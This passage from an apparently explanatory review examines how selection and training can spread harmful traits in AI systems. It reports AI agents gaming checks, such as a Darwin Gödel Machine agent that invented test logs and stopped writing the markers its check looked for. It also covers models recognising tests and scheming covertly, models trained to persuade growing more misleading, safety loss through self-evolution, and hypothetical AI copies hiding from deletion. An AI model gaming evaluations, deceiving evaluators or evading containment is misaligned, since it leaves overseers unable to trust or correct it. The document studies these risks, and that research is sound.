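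The Arena had also stopped showing many models to voters. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that it had retired without notice, compared with 47 on its official list. It removed models with published weights more often than commercial ones. A model's rating can't improve once voters stop seeing it, and its developer learns nothing more from the votes.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes models that compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. They proposed that LMArena bar companies from withdrawing scores, limit the number of private variants per company, distribute contests more fairly, and announce which models it retires.

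LMArena replied that the study contained errors and misleading statements. It had described private testing in its published policy since March 2024, and it invited every developer to submit more models. It argued that a company that submits fewer variants than a rival does so by choice and is not treated unfairly. It also refused to publish the scores of unreleased models, since the public could not test those models. It agreed to change how it distributes contests and said it would create a new sampling method. That change addresses unequal access to data, but a company can still test many variants and release the one that voters like best.

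### Family trees of published models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied the descendants of published models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Each model can have a descriptive page, called a model card, with metadata that can name the model it came from. The researchers built family trees by linking models to their declared parents. Some models had large families spanning many generations, while others had no recorded descendants.

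To measure resemblance, the researchers compared models' metadata and model cards, including licences, languages and descriptions, and treated these features like genetic markers. They did not compare the models' weights. Models in the same family shared more of these traits than unrelated models did, so the heredity condition holds, at least for what people write about their models.

The pattern of resemblance was unusual. Organisms that reproduce asexually usually resemble their parent more than they resemble their siblings, because the differences between siblings include the mutations of both. On Hugging Face, siblings tended to be more alike than parent and child. A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose a trait has two possible values and each child independently changes its parent's value with probability μ. Then:

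chance that parent and child match = 1 − μ

chance that two siblings match = (1 − μ)² + μ²

If the mutation rate μ is 0.1, parent and child match 90 per cent of the time and siblings 82 per cent. If μ is 0.8, parent and child match 20 per cent of the time, but siblings match 68 per cent, because most of them have made the same change. Siblings are more alike than parent and child only when μ is above one half. Laufer and colleagues therefore conclude that mutations in these families are fast and directed. People who fine-tune a general model often want similar things from it, and many use the same software, which fills in their model cards in the same way.

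Three traits changed in a consistent direction from parents to children:

| Trait | Direction of change |
|---|---|
| Licence | From restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones or to "copyleft" licences, which require derived works to stay open |
| Language | From several languages to English only |
| Model card | From longer, individual descriptions to shorter ones, often templates or automatic text |

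The change in licences was surprising because someone who modifies a model usually has no right to loosen the original owner's terms. Laufer and colleagues found that the new licences often violated the old ones. A licence that forbids certain uses can disappear from the record within one generation of models, even though it still applies legally. The shorter cards may also omit warnings that came with the original.

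The shift towards English is harder to interpret. A developer may fine-tune a multilingual model on English text and list only English, but the model may still handle French nearly as well as before. The study shows that the declared purpose became narrower, which is weaker evidence about what the models can do.

All three shifts come from differences between parents and their children, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. They do not show that English-only models leave more descendants. To measure the selection term, a researcher would have to compare how many children parents with different traits have. The two terms could have opposite signs, for instance if developers prefer to build on multilingual models but publish English-only versions.

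### What download and descendant counts measure

Counting downloads or fine-tuned descendants is the obvious way to estimate that selection term, but download counts measure interest in a set of files more accurately than they measure use. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so an automated system that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time. A company may also download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

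Descendant counts are closer to biologists' idea of fitness, but they depend on honest and complete records. Someone who fine-tunes a model may leave the parent's name blank or keep the result private. Training one model on another's output (distillation) can pass on behaviour without copying weights, and often leaves no link in a family tree. This is also why commercial models with secret weights have few recorded descendants, however influential they are. A merged model has several parents, so researchers must decide whether to give each one full credit.

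A model's age distorts both counts. A model with 2,400 fine-tuned descendants after two years has gained 100 a month, while one with 900 after three months has gained 300 a month. But the newer model's growth may come from brief publicity, and only later data would show whether its lineage lasts. Many descendants may also be experiments that nobody uses.

You also can't tell from a high count why people chose the model. It may perform well, run on cheap hardware, have a convenient licence or come from a famous company. Developers may even choose a model because it is already popular. Suppose two equally good models have one descendant each, and each later developer builds on one of them with a probability equal to its current share of the descendants. In the long run, every split is equally likely, so there is a 40 per cent chance that one model ends up with at least 80 per cent of the descendants.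 That model then has a higher recorded fitness, although no trait made it the better choice.

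## Experiments in which selection favoured harmful traits

An experiment on selection needs variation, heredity and a neutral version in which scores don't affect copying, since a trait can also spread by luck. Most experiments on harmful traits in AI lack at least one of these, and some train a single system instead of choosing among several.

### Exploiting the measure

The oldest evidence comes from programs that breed simulated creatures or computer code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, selected from 90 submissions. In many of these accounts, the population raised its score in a way the researchers had not intended.

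In work published in 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, varying both their bodies and their control networks. He wanted creatures that could move around, so he selected for average speed over the ground during a simulated life of ten seconds. The creatures became tall and stiff and moved by falling over. When a rigid pole topples, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so a 10-metre pole covers 5 metres and a taller one covers more. Sims removed the advantage by giving each creature time to fall before the measurement began.

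Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose, and some lineages evolved tall bodies that scored well without moving. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and flipped over without jumping, so that the foot swung up as the head fell. Their scores were nearly ten times higher than before.

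Code can exploit a measure in the same way. GenProg repairs faulty software by making random edits and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave every variant a perfect score. When all variants have the same score, the selection term of the Price equation is zero, so the search no longer favours working programs.

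In these cases the score determined which variants bred, and offspring inherited the bodies or code that had produced high scores. None of the accounts describes a control run with random selection. But when the researchers changed only the criterion, the exploit no longer raised the score, which is good evidence that the criterion had caused it. The collection can't show how often such exploits occur, because its organisers were looking for striking stories.

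A more recent case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that breeds coding agents. Its agents used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the record of earlier work became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a test command and invented the results without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the invented log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. The fault came from the underlying language model, which selection never altered.

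Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate search for agents that did not invent tool use. Their code inserted special markers into the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in text the model wrote, the model had imitated a tool call. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent could earn 1 point for a record without invented tool use, then a second if the model used tools in every call. The agents could not see the checking code.

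In 150 rounds, the search produced one agent that scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool use from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Despite an instruction not to change the markers the check looked for, it had stopped writing them, so the check found nothing whether or not the model was still inventing results.

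The cheating agent ranked first but may not have produced offspring. The run used the same settings as the main experiments, except for the score and the number of tasks, and in those experiments agents with perfect scores do not become parents. A developer who deployed the top scorer would still have copied it. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents cheated more often when they could read the checking code. This suggests that the language model was responding to information about the measure, which GenProg's random edits could not do.

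### Behaving differently under test

A screen can favour variants that have the unwanted trait but do not show it during the test. Charles Ofria, a contributor to the 2018 collection, encountered this problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves.

Ofria was studying how organisms become robust to mutation. Organisms could speed up their own copying by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to exclude this effect from the results. He paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have prevented copying rates from ever rising. They stayed constant at first but later began to climb.

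The test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. They passed the test because they seemed not to copy at all, and then copied quickly in the main environment. Selection favoured this combination because organisms that copied quickly everywhere failed the test, and those that copied slowly everywhere left fewer descendants.

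Ofria then used the same random mixture of inputs in the test as in the main environment. That helped, but some organisms now performed the useful tasks only part of the time. Suppose that an ordinary organism leaves one copy per generation and that one performing a task leaves two. Of a hundred mutants that perform the task half the time, about 50 pass the test. These leave an average of 1.5 copies each per generation, so after two generations they have about 112 descendants, compared with 100 for a hundred ordinary organisms. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have outbred its ancestors.

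This is one of the clearest cases of harmful selection in the literature, because the organisms varied, inherited their code and multiplied at different rates. Randomising the inputs also served as a partial control, since it should have made no difference if the organisms had not been responding to the fixed inputs.

Language models, too, can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research published a study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

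However, Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates these results. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers showed that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not think it is being tested.

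Suppose a model acts covertly in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and 15 per cent of those it doesn't. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 15 = 12.2 per cent. If it later recognises nine tenths of them, the rate falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 per cent. The measured rate falls by about four fifths, although the model still acts covertly in 15 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise. These numbers are invented, and the real models may also have become more honest in situations they did not recognise.

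The resemblance to Ofria's organisms is limited, because OpenAI's training changed each model's weights and did not delete rival versions that failed a test. The models may also have become better at recognising tests simply because they became more capable. Selection would occur if a developer compared several checkpoints and released the one with the fewest covert actions in testing. A checkpoint that recognised more tests would then have an advantage, much like the deceptive programs in Harris's additive model.

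### Gaining at other people's expense

A trait can also help its owner win a competition while harming other people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about contests that push everyone to sacrifice things they value.

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each source, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one.

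One training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the model's reasoning, and discards the other. It then adjusts the weights to make the winning text more likely, by reducing this loss:

loss = −log π(winner | source)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the winning text after reading the source. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the comments of all 20 audience members:

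loss = −log π(winner | source) − Σ log π(commentᵢ | source, both messages)

The models trained once on 1,024 sources per task. They then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new sources, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results of rejection fine-tuning. The last two columns show misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

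| Task and model | Contests won against untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent after training with text feedback. These posts won 57.5 per cent of contests. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts, for both models. Some of the false details were small. A model trained with text feedback advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description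 did not mention. Another changed a report of at least 78 deaths in a bombing to 80.

Winning was less closely linked to misleading people than the paper's abstract suggests. The 6.3 per cent increase in sales and the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing that the abstract reports together come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama gained the 6.3 points in sales, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent of the starting rate. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, and Llama's posts won more contests while containing less disinformation.

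Some of the changes could also easily be due to chance. Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, or from about 9 to 15 pitches out of 1,024. The count for its social media posts rose from 17 to about 41, or 49 with text feedback, which is much harder to attribute to chance. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, which reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency but not of chance in a single training run.

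The outcome also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography, training again raised the models' win rates. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent of its starting rate and populism by 19 per cent. But election disinformation did not change on average, even though the models gained votes, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

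El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants preferred the pitches of a Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to its 55.9 per cent in the simulation. The result therefore held for human judges, but the test didn't measure whether misleading claims caused their preference. Real buyers can also look up a product, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that such knowledge could reduce the reward for making up claims.

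Selection acted on the messages in each pair, and training on the chosen messages carried its effect into the model's weights. The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones, so it can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of training a model on its own writing. Training another model on messages picked at random from each pair would separate the two. If that model became equally misleading, competition would not be the cause. It is similarly unclear whether selection for user approval caused GPT-4o's sycophancy, because user approval was only one of several changes to the training.

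### Losing safety as a by-product

Training a model on its own output can make it less safe, even when nobody rewards harmful behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and calls a harmful change of this kind "misevolution".

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues examined several systems, including Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. Every model that had trained on data it generated gave fewer safe responses afterwards, although the data contained no openly harmful material. The researchers tested two such models every ten steps during 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, lost its ability to refuse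 some harmful instructions and no longer avoided fraudulent websites.

Shao and colleagues tried to restore one Absolute-Zero model's safety with a short round of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the level before self-training. Comparing each model with its earlier self shows that something in the training reduced safety, but not whether better coding required that loss.

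Memory can change an agent's behaviour without altering its weights. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with those summaries in its context. They used the same harmful requests to test a workflow, the fixed sequence of steps that an agent follows. In both cases, they tried adding a warning to the agent's instructions.

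| Agent and result | Before | After | After, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with memory: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful attacks rose by only 20. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor fully did what the attacker wanted. The warning told it to treat its memories as references and to decide independently. A long context might also weaken the agent's caution, so researchers could give it unrelated text of the same length to test whether the strategies themselves had this effect.

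Another memory test, by Shao and colleagues, included a control. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. In one case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Across seven models, an average of 71.8 per cent of responses harmed the interests of users or of the business. None did when the models had no memory, so the histories caused the harm. A warning reduced the average to 51.4 per cent.

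Because the researchers wrote those histories, the test shows that a misleading memory can corrupt an agent, but not that agents acquire such memories by themselves. A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations tested whether they do. The agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply.

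The results for tools are weaker evidence of change over time. Eight models each attempted 25 pairs of tasks, in which the agent could make a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it in a second where security mattered. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely, with GPT-4o worst at 76 per cent. There is no baseline for how often the same agents would have made such mistakes without a stored tool. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of public software projects. The best of six models rejected only 7.28 per cent of the copies, although an instruction to check for danger raised its rate to 69.0 per cent. The agents in this test had not evolved, so it measures carelessness about outside code rather than a loss of safety.

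The workflow experiment comes closest to selection among variants. The program AFlow started with a workflow that wrote a single answer and searched for better workflows over 20 rounds, using scores on coding problems. Shao and colleagues then tested the highest-scoring workflow, which generated three answers and had a language model combine or choose among them. When one answer contained only a harmless simulation of an attack and another contained working code, this last step could favour the working code because it was more detailed.

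A simple calculation shows how much damage such a step can do. If each attempt refuses with a probability of 0.363, and the final step passes on a refusal only when all three attempts refuse, the overall refusal rate is:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 per cent

The measured rate was 5.6 per cent. The match may be partly luck, because the three attempts are not fully independent. But the calculation shows that a workflow can become much less safe even if the model does not change. Generating three answers raises the chance that at least one contains correct code, but also the chance that at least one complies with a request the model should refuse.

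### Selection among variants or training of one system

Several of these experiments studied the training of a single system, though writers sometimes describe them all as evolution. The table lists what competed in each experiment and what carried the trait forward.

| Experiment | What competed | What carried the trait forward |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual creatures and GenProg | Bodies or programs | Copies with random changes |
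| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | The agent's code |
| Ofria's organisms | Programs that copy themselves | The program's code |
| AFlow | Workflows | The workflow's code |
| *Moloch's Bargain* | Two messages from one model | Changes to the model's weights |
| OpenAI's training against scheming | No separate variants of the model | Changes to the model's weights |
| Absolute-Zero | No separate variants of the model | Changes to the model's weights |
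| Agents with memory | No separate variants of the agent | Stored strategies or experiences |

The term "self-evolving" doesn't imply that variants of a system compete. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) requires that some signal of success guide a self-evolving agent's changes, that the changes last beyond one session, and that the agent itself decide when and what to change. An agent that only stores every interaction fails the first requirement. A single model that trains on its own output can meet all three, even though it has no competing variants.

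Selection and training can also combine. A test that compares only the first agents with the last can't separate their effects, which are the two terms of the Price equation. A developer who finds that safety has fallen would therefore not know whether to change the training or how agents are selected.

El and Zou come close to measuring the selection part. They report a strong positive correlation between gains in success and increases in harmful content in 8 of 10 combinations of model and trait. But each combination includes only two trained versions, so a correlation across these and the untrained model is weak evidence. A better estimate would require measuring the success rate and the rate of harmful messages for each of many trained variants.

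Researchers could easily make the missing comparison for AFlow by giving the harmful requests to workflows picked at random from the same search. If their refusal rates were also near 5.6 per cent, the loss of safety would come from the way AFlow writes new workflows. If most of them still refused about as often as the original workflow, the cause would be choosing the workflow that codes best.

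## The dispute over natural selection among AI systems

In almost every experiment on selection among AI systems, people write the rule for which variants get copied. Researchers disagree about whether people will keep that control outside the laboratory, and about which traits would spread if people lost it.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, set out the main case for concern in 2023. It has three premises and a conclusion:

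1. AI systems vary, developers copy features of some of them, and some systems are more successful than others.
2. Competition among companies and among states weakens deliberate human choice, so natural selection may come to dominate AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

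Hendrycks illustrates the effect of competition with a story he calls speculative. Companies hand work to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and more reliable than staff. Supervisors check the results carefully at first but stop after months of making no corrections. The companies then give their agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that hold back lose business. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only not to get caught. The less restricted agent can do everything the other can and more, so Hendrycks expects it to perform better.

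Extra options help an agent spread only if its owner gains more from them than the owner loses in fines, customers and reputation. Hendrycks mentions fines, but he doesn't estimate how often breaking the law would be profitable. He argues that careful developers can't solve the problem alone, because other developers' less altruistic agents would outcompete theirs. He also expects the loss of control to reinforce itself. Agents that seek power would persuade people to supervise them less, and agents embedded in power grids or financial systems would be hard to switch off. If such agents also designed their successors, the original designers' intentions would soon matter little.

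The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the argument lacked a formal model. In terms of the Price equation, such a model would have to show that selfish systems leave more copies than others and that retraining doesn't cancel the effect. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect both but estimates neither. Harris's model of self-designing programs now derives the spread of deception from explicit assumptions, including that deceiving evaluators increases fitness.

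### Kinship, reciprocity and groups

Natural selection sometimes favours helping others, and biologists have several explanations for this. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks thinks the conditions these explanations require are unlikely to hold between humans and AI systems that surpass them in every kind of thinking.

One explanation is kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives may carry it too. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, this happens when:

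r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Two exact copies of an AI system would have a relatedness of 1, and an AI system and a human would have a relatedness of 0. Kin selection would therefore favour cooperation among copies but would not favour helping people.

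Reciprocity requires a partner who can return the favour. If a helper gives up 1 unit and the partner later returns 3 with a probability of one half, the helper gains 0.5 on average. If the partner can return only 1, the helper loses on average unless the return is certain, in which case the helper breaks even. People would be like this second partner if AI systems could do everything for themselves more efficiently than people could do it for them. A good reputation among humans would also be worth little to systems that no longer needed human help.

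Selection between groups can favour cooperation because cooperative groups outcompete divided ones. But if human members slowed a group down, a group of only AI systems would do better than a mixed one. Selection would then favour groups of AI systems that cooperate with each other and exclude people.

These arguments apply to a future in which AI systems don't need people. At present, humans provide the hardware, electricity and money, and a model that displeases them may lose all its copies. A system's entire fitness therefore depends on people's choices, so reciprocity is not its main reason to serve them. Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this dependence.

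### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that this tells us much about the result. They draw on a later work by Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" by how closely they resemble the standard cases in biology. The table adapts their comparison.

| Feature | Standard biological case | AI development |
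|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of changes | Mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rival lineages, as companies borrow ideas |
| Accuracy of copying | Very high, with occasional errors | Potentially so high that copying adds no variation |

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, so they don't have to try changes at random and wait for the failures to die out. The more that intelligent agents direct evolution, the less it resembles the process that made animals selfish.

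That is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will turn out like wild animals, but it doesn't show that selfishness won't spread. The selection term of the Price equation depends only on whether selfish variants leave more copies. Engineers with foresight could still favour such variants by mistake, or because the variants make money.

The stronger part of the reply concerns who chooses which individuals reproduce. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication by control over reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies and exclude dogs that attack people, and this intense selection has made dogs friendlier to humans. Breeders who wanted dogs that fight other animals produced those too. House cats are only partly domesticated because many choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and regains control of its reproduction is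 feral.

On this view, companies, customers and regulators are breeding AI systems to be helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, and argue that even ruthless market competition differs from blind selection. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model exceeded its authorised scope, fits their account. The flattering GPT-4o update fits it less well. Breeders get the traits they reward, which may not be the ones they want, and although people controlled every step of that release, they still spread a trait that the company didn't want.

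Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that superintelligent systems could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive. Domestication doesn't rule this out. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, but that many domesticated organisms have returned to it.

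### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up this possibility in their 2026 paper on evolvable AI. They argue that current research is moving towards Darwinian selection among AI systems, whereas Hendrycks claims that the market already subjects them to it. They also argue that the danger doesn't depend on AI surpassing human intelligence. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they call human-level general intelligence "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity". They consider it more important whether a system is complex enough to evolve further complexity. Intelligence may be the wrong measure of the danger, since viruses have none and still cause epidemics.

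They also expect AI to evolve unusually fast, because an AI system could search for what it needs, while bacteria can take up only the genes they happen to encounter. As the technology site Stuff explains their argument, a language model could predict which functions would help it survive and replicate, then find suitable code and add it to itself. A lineage that lacked a way to rent servers could copy finished code for doing so instead of evolving the ability through many small changes.

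Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent direction to produce less Darwinian results, while Müller and colleagues expect it to produce faster and more dangerous ones. The disagreement is partly about who directs the changes. An engineer adds a module with human purposes in mind, but an agent that adds one to keep itself running makes selection for survival more effective, because it supplies useful variation much faster than chance would. In Lo and Zhao's model, agents that search and learn adapt in a small fraction of the generations that selection alone requires.

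### Why breeding for intelligence may differ from breeding cattle

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at opening gates, but the cognitive ability that developers select for in AI systems also helps those systems understand their tests, find weaknesses in their restrictions and persuade their supervisors. Boudry quotes their claim that selection for cognitive capacity works by "closing the very gap that enables human control".

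Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't create a desire to escape. Developers have selected chess programs for decades, and programs far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control than weaker ones. He thinks a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a limited test of this claim because they only choose moves on a board. They have no access to files, passwords or people that could help them escape, so a stronger program gains no new way to resist control. The coding agents that OpenAI and others now sell do have such access. But Boudry is right that ability and motive are separate. A capable agent that never tries to avoid its restrictions is safer than a weaker one that does, and developers can select against such attempts if they can detect them. Müller and colleagues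 doubt that detection will keep up with the agents' growing ability.

### How imperfect containment selects for escape

Müller and colleagues also argue that incomplete control selects most strongly for traits that defeat it. Antibiotics kill most bacteria, but the survivors, which include those the drug affects least, produce the next population. Attempts to delete uncontrolled AI systems could similarly select for systems that are harder to delete.

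Imagine a million unauthorised copies, of which 1,000 can hide from a search. Each search deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide. If no copies multiply between searches, the expected numbers are:

| | Ordinary copies | Copies that hide | Share that hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one search | 9,990 | 500 | 5% |
| After two searches | 100 | 250 | 71% |
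| After three searches | 1 | 125 | 99% |

The searches have deleted almost all the copies, but if the searches stop and the survivors multiply, nearly all of the new copies will be able to hide. Despite this selection for evasion, the defenders can still win if they keep searching, because the hidden copies survive in the long run only if they at least double in number between searches. Containment can therefore succeed without being perfect, provided that it removes copies faster than they multiply and the copies don't get better at hiding.

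Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be hard to eliminate, but he expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe. Hackers have written viruses that alter their own code, and defenders have responded before the viruses infected every computer. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, either. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved too quickly for anyone to respond, and he expects obedient AI systems to help hunt it down. This record is encouraging, but computer viruses haven't been able to study a new defence and plan a way around it. The outcome would depend on whether the defending systems were far enough ahead in skill and computing power.

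### Many breeders or an ecosystem

Much of the dispute concerns models with published weights. Müller and colleagues argue that the spread of these models resembles ecology more than breeding. Even if the original developer selects for docility, social media companies may select for skill at holding attention, criminals for skill at attacking computers, and other users for skill at evading filters.

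Boudry answers that even when there are many breeders, people are still doing the selecting. Medieval farmers and dog owners produced their crops and breeds through countless separate decisions, many of them unconscious. He adds that because breeders' preferences vary, AI systems are less likely to all end up with the same dangerous trait. When criminals breed a system for attacks, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes.

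Boudry also objects to calling such systems selfish, comparing it to saying that poodle genes manipulate people who like fluffy dogs. This objection matters more for explaining the harm than for preventing it. A system that criminals have bred to spread through other people's computers may keep spreading after the criminals lose interest. Its survival would then no longer depend on anyone's preference, and the breeder scenario would have become an ecosystem scenario without a clear moment of escape.

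Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about the Darwin Gödel Machine. They describe its open-ended search as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as domestication because people still choose the benchmarks. His case is stronger, since none of the machine's agents reproduces outside the experiment.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry first published his criticism in Quillette in May 2026, in the essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* then published a shorter version as a commentary, with a reply by Müller and colleagues on 2 July 2026.

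Müller and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. As worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration, it holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that when some experts consider the collapse of society possible, policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also note that nobody can be confident about how much time remains, because AI companies disclose little and the timing of self-accelerating progress is hard to predict.

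Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that precaution also does harm. He blames it for premature deaths from the fossil fuels that countries burned instead of using nuclear power. He also cites the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, when the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he accepts stricter rules when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore disagree more about how urgent the threat is than about this ban.

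Müller and colleagues also say that tests of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers observe behaviour without understanding what produces it. Such tests can miss rare failures. A system that passes all of 10,000 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). At that rate, a system that carried out 100 million tasks a day would fail at 30,000 of them.

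Boudry agrees that this is a risk but notes that breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison understates the problem, because a breeder who misjudges a dog gets one dangerous dog and perhaps a litter, while a company that misjudges a model may release a million copies with the same fault.

### Deception and goals

Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, would give AI systems leverage over people. A system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

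Boudry thinks it is a mistake to apply the biological concept of deception to language models. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no conscious intention to deceive, but its genes spread because the pattern fools predators. He argues that a deployed language model gains no such benefit, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He thinks language models produce deceptive text because they learned to continue human stories, just as they will profess love in a romance.

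This argument works for a single conversation that nobody records. It is less convincing for selection among variants, where deceiving an evaluator can affect how many copies a variant leaves. Ofria's digital organisms gained copies this way without any intentions, and a checkpoint that can detect honesty tests could do the same. Boudry is right that deceptive text alone doesn't show that this has happened. A researcher would have to find that deceptive variants left more copies because they deceived, and that their copies inherited the tendency.

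Boudry also distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Animals have drives that last across situations, including a drive to stay alive. A programmed system has a narrow target that depends on its current task, and it is idle without one. He thinks people who fear AI domination often shift from the narrow meaning to the broad one. The distinction is useful, but natural selection doesn't require drives. In the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, prompts that kept agents solvent spread even though the agents knew nothing about bankruptcy. Systems that tend to persist could likewise become common in an uncontrolled population before any of them had a drive to survive.

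### How close the ecosystem scenario is

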